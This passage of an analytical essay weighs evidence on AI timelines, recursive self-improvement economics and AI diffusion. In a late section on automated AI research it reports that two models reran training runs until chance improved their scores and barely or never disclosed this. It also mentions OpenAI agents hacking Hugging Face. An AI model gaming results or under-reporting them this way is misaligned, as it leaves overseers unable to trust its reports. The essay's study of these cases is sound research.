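These objections probably do not explain the whole gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on actual work at the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on its index of benchmark performance. ML researchers could accept all of these results, from METR and from the companies, and still disagree about which tasks matter for Carlsmith's premise. Hacking is close to METR's kind of task, and military strategy much less so, because a hacker finds out at once whether an attempt worked.

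### What it takes to extend a trend

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings from a 16-hour horizon. Agents will reach a one-year horizon in a little over two years if each doubling takes four months, or in about four years if each takes seven months. Both estimates depend on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm.

Extrapolating the trend assumes that growth stays exponential. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves in 2025, and the exponential fitted best. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve, which rises and then levels off, to the data because it has seen no slowdown. But the lower half of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, and small differences in early data can imply very different ceilings. Growth could therefore still level off later, even though an exponential has fitted well so far.

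The calculation also treats every doubling as equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This gives more reason to distrust extrapolations from the years when models were progressing through the 2-to-30-minute range than extrapolations from the past year.

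Even with a correct extrapolation, forecasters must choose a horizon that counts as enough, and nobody knows which one does. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had used METR's horizons to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its programmers than its coding AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they now say this method has "huge weaknesses", partly because it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to that point.

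Scaling laws describe something more regular, the way a model's errors fall as developers make it larger and train it on more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

to hundreds of language models. L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and A and B are constants. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. To halve the part of the error above E, developers need about 8 times as many weights and 12 times as much text. Computation grows with the product of the two, so they need roughly 90 times as much of it.

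An ML researcher can use such a formula to predict the result of the next training run with some confidence. Inferring abilities from prediction error requires a further assumption, because no one knows what value of L a model would need to run a laboratory or win an election. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress.

AI progress also depends on how much computation is available. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Six years of fourfold growth would multiply it by about 4,000. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expects the world's largest data centres to draw 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, 2.6 times as much as in 2024. Nearly all the remaining growth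 would have to come from better chips and from longer training runs that use a larger share of those data centres. ML researchers can judge how much more engineers could get out of a given amount of computation, but they have no special knowledge of how fast utilities can build power stations or how long investors will keep funding the growth.

### LeCun's argument for a ceiling

LeCun has argued since at least 2022 that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however large they get. He thinks they lack, or have only in primitive form, a grasp of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan. He thinks this is because they learn from text. In early 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, some fifty times as much data as the text used to train the largest language models. A child also learns what happens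 when someone pushes a cup off a table. He wants a new kind of system that would learn from video to predict what will happen next in abstract terms, without predicting every pixel, and would plan by simulating the results of possible actions.

He also argues that errors accumulate as a language model produces an answer one piece of text at a time. If each piece has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the answer never recovers, an answer of n pieces stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 pieces has a 37 percent chance of being correct, and an answer of 10,000 pieces has a chance below one in 20,000.

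The formula is correct if errors are permanent and e stays fixed, but recent results are evidence against both conditions. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to work through problems at length, and these models often notice a mistake and go back. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The solutions were long written proofs, in which one uncorrected error can ruin the result. METR's horizons are also evidence that errors have become rarer. If an agent fails at a constant rate per hour of human work, doubling its horizon means halving that rate, and horizons have doubled many times.

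One of LeCun's examples failed much earlier. In January 2022 he told an interviewer that no text explains that an object on a table will move when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. By early 2023 chatbots were answering such questions correctly. The comparison with a child also has a weakness, because people born blind develop ordinary intelligence without that visual data.

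LeCun can reply that companies no longer rely on text prediction alone. They also train models on images, apply reinforcement learning and give them tools, which could all be seen as repairs to the defects he described. That defence has some force, but if his ceiling applies only to models trained on text prediction alone, it gives little reason to forecast slower progress in the systems companies actually build.

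The 2026 results better fit the version LeCun now defends, which makes an exception for mathematics and software. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and in those two fields a program can supply it. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to show, as in choosing a research direction, and this is where METR found its models weakest. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology," told *MIT Technology Review* that this did not surprise him. But the models' rating for designing evaluations rose within a year, which is evidence against a hard ceiling. Nearly all of METR's tasks take place on a computer, so they cannot test LeCun's claim about the physical world.

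LeCun's own estimate is weak support for expecting a long wait. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, though it could take much longer. He has left Meta to start a company that works on methods other than language models. An ML finding that language models had stopped improving would therefore apply to only one route to human-level AI, and people would still have to guess how soon researchers will find another.

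### How well experts have forecast AI

In 2023, Katja Grace's group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

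Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task could fill every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it came out 69 years later. Respondents asked about occupations first estimated when particular jobs, such as surgeon, would be automated, and thought of a job that would be among the last to go. A concrete job may bring to mind difficulties that "every task" does not. Whatever the cause, respondents with the same expertise gave very different answers because of the wording, so neither date should be treated as a measurement. The dates also change quickly, since the same two questions had produced 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations a year earlier.

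Forecasts about nearer events can be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. Several of the tournament's questions about AI now have known answers. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

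| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Knowledge of the field seems to have helped, but not enough to make the forecasts accurate. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four forecasts wrong, so the errors are not independent.

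The institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 to build a longer record. Each month it puts new questions to more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers, and to about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panellists give probabilities and written reasons, and the institute repeats some questions later to see who has changed their mind.

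In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The forecast was badly wrong, although GPT-5.2's score represents only five correct answers out of 15.

The panel did little better on METR's measure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert expected the 80 percent horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Mythos result of just over three hours came out before the survey closed. The median expert also gave even odds that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from three hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings, or under a year even at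 the slower, seven-month pace, so the experts must have expected the trend to slow sharply.

That survey also covered artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined it as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

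News reports tend to omit the assumption that AGI will arrive this century. If the chance of that is 80 percent, and the experts' median date under that assumption is 2050, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40 percent. The experts put the conditional chance at 75 percent by 2065, and interpolating between the two dates gives an overall chance of 50 percent by about 2057. They put the conditional chance at 25 percent by 2039, which makes the overall chance by then about 20 percent.

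### Why the panel and the AI Futures Project are decades apart

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within three years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's forecasts as of November 10. All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Such an AI would be so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The authors also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

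| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Even odds by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can fill every occupation | Even odds by 2116 |
| Panel's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, as the institute defines it | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Panel's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, as the institute defines it | 2047, if before 2100 |
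| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI outdoes top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Different definitions explain part of the gap between the forecasts. An AI that replaces researchers at one company need not do the work of lawyers or teachers, so the superhuman researcher could arrive well before the panel's AGI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists half a dozen events that people may mean by "timelines", from the first system with some ability to the moment when human decisions no longer matter. But the group's other milestone requires more skill than the panel's AGI, and the group still expects it more than twenty years earlier. The panel also requires that its AGI be on the market below a set price and that a majority of panellists agree it qualifies, which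 might add a few years.

More of the gap probably comes from method. Panellists make an overall judgment and can allow for war, regulation, a collapse in investment or an obstacle nobody has thought of. Lifland and colleagues extend several recent trends and combine them with a model in which AI speeds up its own development. A simple extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing experiments gives the third quarter of 2027, and a similar one of how much researchers say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Any method in which progress speeds up further progress gives a much earlier date if recent progress has been fast.

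The panel also answered half a year earlier, before the evidence that most influenced the group, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic had METR redact most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This is thin support for so large a change of mind, at least for readers who have not seen the redacted parts. Mowshowitz also expects fast progress and thinks people should have shortened their forecasts months ago, but still puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent.

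Selection affects both the AI Futures Project and the panel. People who join a group like the AI Futures Project already took the subject seriously, as did many safety researchers, so their agreement is weak evidence. The panel has hundreds of members from several fields, but few of them work mainly on AI timelines, and on average they change their views slowly.

The panel underestimated progress on benchmarks, while *AI 2027* overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to roughly 75 percent. The AI Futures Project has changed its dates repeatedly. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months.

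The panel underestimated progress on benchmarks, which is a reason to expect AGI sooner than its median forecast, but a weaker reason than it seems. Those benchmarks are tests that a program can mark, whereas the panel's definition of AGI covers whole occupations, which are full of messy work where agents still disappoint. A forecaster could therefore be far too pessimistic about LiveCodeBench and still be about right on AGI. The most useful evidence in the next year or two will be how fast agents improve at real work inside companies. Dates around 2050 will be hard to defend if agents' success at that work rises as quickly as benchmark scores have. If it lags as far behind as Naam thinks, forecasts of AGI in 2027 will be the first to prove wrong.

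## Whether AI can rapidly speed up its own development

The AI Futures Project's early dates depend on AI speeding up AI research. I. J. Good thought that once machines could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He was describing a loop in technological development, which could run through a company where AI agents, human researchers and data centres all contribute to the next model. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, such a loop does not need a single program that rewrites its own code.

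The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more careful form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). It has three premises:

1. Human-level AI will exist before long.
2. If it does, AI more intelligent than any human will exist soon after.
3. If that does, superintelligence will exist soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He allows that a disaster, a ban or some other obstacle could stop the process. The third premise rests on his proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. To use invented numbers, a system 10 percent more capable than its designers would design a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, and the 25th system would be almost eleven times as capable as the original designers.

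The thesis leaves out how much work each generation takes. If the twenty-fifth improvement needs a thousand times as much research as the first, each generation will take longer to arrive, even though each is a better researcher than the last. ML researchers can find out whether AI can do AI research, but whether progress then explodes depends on the returns to research effort, meaning how much progress extra research produces as the easy discoveries run out. Economists who study growth have measured such returns in other industries for decades. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply those economists' methods to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and conclude that even a machine of the kind Good imagined might not set off an explosion.

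### A model of returns to research

The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995. Applied to AI, it says

rate of improvement in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, so doubling A halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. R is research effort and δ is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

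Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and λ is 1. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles whenever A does. Each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much research as the one before. Since R also doubles each time, each doubling of A takes less time than the last if 2^β is below 2, and more time if it is above 2. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

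| Research needed for each doubling, relative to the one before | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9 months | 27 days | 3.8 years |
| 1.9 times | 11.4 months | 7.6 months | 8 years |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 2.1 times | 12.6 months | 18.6 months | 12.6 years |
| 2.5 times | 15 months | 7.5 years | 33 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. In the top row, infinitely many further doublings would fit into the following three months, which is physically impossible, so the formula must stop applying before then. The rows for 1.9 and 2.1 are on opposite sides of the threshold, but their times for ten doublings differ by less than five years. An acceleration can therefore sustain itself and still be slow. Anyone who expects AI to overtake humanity within months has to assume either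 returns well above the threshold or a very fast start.

Economists summarise this with the return to research, λ / β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. In this model, the threshold is a return of 1.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an intelligence explosion assumes far better returns than anyone has shown. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis partly by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with average people, who designed nothing like it. Thorstad replies that a difference within the human range is weak evidence about what happens far outside it. His most important evidence is that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than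 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

That example supports Thorstad's argument less than it seems to. Chip density doubled about every two years, or some 21 times over the period, while the number of researchers rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. The return was therefore about five doublings of density for each doubling of researchers. Manufacturers had to keep hiring because chips could not do research on chips. If the research force had grown in proportion to density, progress would have accelerated sharply. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the general point about AI in 2025, arguing that diminishing returns stop an explosion only if they outpace the growth in research effort. Thorstad could fairly respond that chips are exceptional, since Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy as a whole imply a return of about a third.

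Thorstad also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. But a chess rating has no natural scale, so a hundred extra points might represent a small improvement or a large one. The choice of scale doesn't affect Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration, which depends only on how much more research gets done with a better model. Thorstad is right that physical limits must eventually end growth, but those limits could lie far beyond human ability, and a catastrophe would not need infinite growth.

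His objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. A process that depends on several inputs can go no faster than the scarcest one allows, and AI research needs human judgment, data and chips as well as ideas.

### What current data imply

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress already sustains itself. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate that software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. On these figures, progress sustains itself if each additional index point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, raises research productivity by at least 15 percent.

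The estimate of the actual effect uses a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI. Anthropic's models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so productivity rose by about 9 percent per point. The survey answers are very likely too high, so the true figure is probably even further below the threshold. But 9 percent is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, the figure for those points would be 17 percent.

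The result also depends heavily on how fast software efficiency has been growing. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is tenfold a year. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent figure. Using another estimate they list, 2.5-fold a year, raises it to about 18 percent. METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast doesn't settle the question either, because a single doubling of speed can happen above or below the threshold.

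In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating research effort as one quantity. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he separates the share of research tasks AI can do at all from the amount of work it does per chip. An intelligence explosion requires fast enough progress in both. If AI only does more work per chip, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. On his figures, AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold, however many copies a company ran. If AI only learns to do more tasks, the company has to divide the same chips among more and more of them.

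Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, again with a threshold of 1. These estimates are very uncertain, with the one for efficiency ranging from 0.45 to 2.52, and an explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all his other inputs together. AI companies could measure that rate, and publishing it would reduce much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion. But his simulations leave out the need for chips to run experiments, which is the bottleneck that sceptics mention most.

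### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers use most of their computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would multiply the AI systems doing research while the number of chips for experiments stayed the same. The additional researchers might make up for this by choosing experiments better and learning more from small ones, or they might have to wait for chips.

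Economists measure how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which companies raise computing power per researcher when researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to computing power. Suppose the two inputs carry equal weight and the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed. With an elasticity of 2, research output rises about thirtyfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it almost doubles, and even a billionfold increase in researchers would not more than double it.

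*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the threshold depends on whether the elasticity is above or below 1. If it is above 1, an explosion is possible under the kind of condition in the table. If it is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get so much easier to find as the field advances that a fixed number of human researchers would cause one without AI. Whitfill and Wu think that is implausible, and most economists would agree.

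They then estimated the elasticity from the wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computing power of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of the calculation gave 2.58 and another gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

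Both versions use the same 27 data points but define the input differently. In the first, the input is raw computing power, which became much cheaper relative to researchers. Companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when one thing can replace another. In the second, the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers could not replace them.

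ML research can help decide between the two measures by testing the same methods on models of several sizes. If a method that improves a small model reliably improves a large one, raw computing power is the better measure. If the benefits of many methods appear only at full size, the number of large experiments is the better measure. Some evidence supports the pessimistic version. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pre-training methods have improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

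Whitfill and Wu also had weak data. They had to assume that research computing was always one third of training computing, in every company and every year, and they warn that the lower estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. A year later both joined Cunningham's group, which still calls their findings inconclusive. The group suggests that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. Ho and Whitfill likewise argue that the debate relies on weak data and that experiments are the best way to make progress.

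*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a bottleneck. Suppose two researchers have to test ideas one at a time. One recognises the best available idea 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent of the time, and otherwise both guess. However rare good ideas are, the better researcher finds the next one at most nine times as fast, because each test takes both researchers the same amount of time. This limit assumes that every idea needs a test, and a researcher who could predict results would skip many tests.

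### Measuring AI as a researcher

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. On each of eight AI research problems, the model under test described experiments in words, and the same second AI system always wrote the code and ran it on a single chip. This setup separates judgment about experiments from programming skill. Each attempt had 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, had at least two work on each problem under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

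The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning roughly that it reached the same score with less than half the chip time. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

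TasteVal bears directly on the experiment bottleneck, because a researcher who needs half the chip time can do as much with one chip as another researcher can with two. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments, and found that the best model's error was about halfway between that of a naive guess and the smallest error that random variation allows. If models steadily improved at this, they would partly make up for a fixed stock of chips, which would loosen the limit in Luuk's argument.

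Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into Cunningham and colleagues' model as what they call a naive extrapolation. If AI directs every experiment and no money goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself over most of the plausible range. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in it once experiments take more than about 30 percent of the budget. Companies were probably closer to the second case in 2024, when salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model and experiments used most of the computing. The British government's AI Security Institute writes in its *Technical primer* of November 2026 that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

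Other results in the same study are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final answers, regardless of how quickly they reached them, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tried became roughly half as efficient. None of the 540 final submissions they classified contained a new invention, but this is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because none of the human experts' submissions did either.

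Small improvements can still run out. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares research to an orchard where AI picks the lowest fruit first. In a related example from Cunningham and colleagues, the cost of running a system has two equal parts, and AI can reduce only one. Eliminating that part halves the total cost, and then progress stalls. To people inside a company, such a spurt would at first look much like the start of an intelligence explosion.

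Open-ended research is a better test of how much work still needs people, the quantity that limits Tadepalli's model. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original papers' authors graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and when reviewers criticised a study's design, they added caveats instead of changing it.

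Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. But Opus 4.8 also took part in TasteVal, where it was 84 percent as efficient as the best human attempts. It was close to expert level when someone else had set the problem and supplied a score, but far below that level when it had to decide what would count as an answer. The agents also left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. More AI labour adds little to research effort if the agents do not know how to use it, so an estimate of R that only counts copies of the AI will be too high.

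*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to develop a new training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the published method in training did better but still fell short of the human result, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

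Both of the original models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention it. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves. If a company has to do the same, the number of people it can trust to check results limits how much research it can hand over to AI agents, even when the agents' ideas are good.

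## Whether capable AI spreads fast and unsafe systems get deployed

A company whose AI agents do research faster than people can check it must either wait for the checks or trust the agents. Banks, hospitals and armies will face the same choice if agents keep improving. Carlsmith's argument requires that some organisations give capable systems real power and that developers release systems whose safety is doubtful. ML researchers can measure how often a system fails, but economics and politics mostly determine whether a hospital will accept that failure rate or a developer will delay a launch because of it.

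### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity, which changed almost everything, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. The paper uses the phrase "normal technology" to describe today's AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. Evidence can support or undermine the description and the prediction, but the recommendation also depends on what people value.

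The prediction depends on a distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion, which Narayanan illustrates with recent examples. In invention, researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. In innovation, companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion, the slowest stage, begins when people use the products. A developer can improve a model within months, but a hospital that wants the model to prescribe drugs needs trials, insurance, new procedures and perhaps a new law. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's use in safety-critical work to lag decades behind its technical capability.

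Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's premises are about ML. They hold that benchmark scores are poor evidence of usefulness in real work, which ML researchers can test. The gap between agents' benchmark results and their success on OpenAI's own research tasks supports this claim so far. The delay in dangerous uses also depends on how unreliable AI remains. ML researchers can measure how fast failure rates fall, but not what failure rate a regulator will accept. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that superintelligence is "incoherent as usually conceptualized" is largely philosophical, and benchmarks can't test their claim that organisations and laws change slowly.

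In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but that would not be evidence against it. A stronger objection is that AI can help with its own adoption. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, but an AI agent can itself write the software that connects it to a hospital's records. ML researchers can test how well agents do such work. But agents cannot grant themselves a licence or take legal responsibility for a patient, so they would shorten some delays but not others.

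A dangerous system might also cause damage before it is sold. Developers can use their strongest models in their own research before selling them, and the long delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe mostly come after that stage. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face didn't need approval from a hospital or regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the incident led OpenAI to tighten its security, and that people usually learn to manage new technology this way. That answer is reasonable if the early failures are small enough to learn from.

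### What economists expect from capable AI

Economists also disagree about how fast AI will spread. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sorts credible views on AI and jobs into three loose groups. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much white-collar labour over roughly the next decade, the "patient" expect gradual change over several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more work for people than it eliminates.

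Most forecasts of AI's economic effects combine a guess about what AI will be able to do with a guess about what the economy will do with it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked about the two separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Each participant gave probabilities to three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030:

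- **Slow:** AI assists people. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI works as a collaborator. It can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outdoes every freelance programmer and paralegal, and it can finish years of research in months or days.

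An ability counted only if AI could perform the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios described what AI can do but did not specify how widely people would use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The AI experts' averages were almost the same, at 38, 46 and 16 percent, and superforecasters were slightly more sceptical of fast progress.

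The table gives each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth, averaged over the five years before 2030 and before 2050.

| AI progress by 2030 | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2030 | AI experts, 2050 | Superforecasters, 2030 | Superforecasters, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Moderate | 2.6% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
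| Rapid | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| No scenario assumed | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The economists forecast that rapid progress would make the US economy about 25 percent larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect. The growth they forecast in that case, 3.5 percent a year, is still below the American average for 1951 to 1973. The reason they gave most often for not expecting faster growth was that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as electrification and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. They were far from certain, however. If progress is rapid, the median economist sees a 10 percent chance that growth around 2050 will be below 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it will be above 7 percent.

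Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), writing for the Anthropic Institute, describe an "extreme" scenario in which US growth rises to 15 percent a year by 2030. They assume that AI is actually performing almost half of today's cognitive work by then, whereas Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario requires only that AI be able to. Much of the gap between 3.3 and 15 percent may therefore come from the assumption about how fast AI is adopted.

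The survey is a limited guide to what economists think. Only about 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed it, and the final sample had just two of the famous economists they had hoped to recruit. The survey website also prominently displayed historical growth rates, which may have pulled forecasts towards those rates.

In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the main survey. The panel's median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, twice the figure in the main survey. If progress was rapid, the panel's computer scientists expected growth of 5 percent by 2030, compared with 3 percent among its economists. Computer scientists probably know better what such systems could do, but economists know more about how companies and markets absorb new technology, so the economists' growth forecasts deserve more deference.

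### Whether forecasters disagree about AI or about the economy

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) compared 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. He concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics" (quoted in Karger et al.). If he is right, ML researchers could resolve much of the disagreement by establishing what AI will be able to do.

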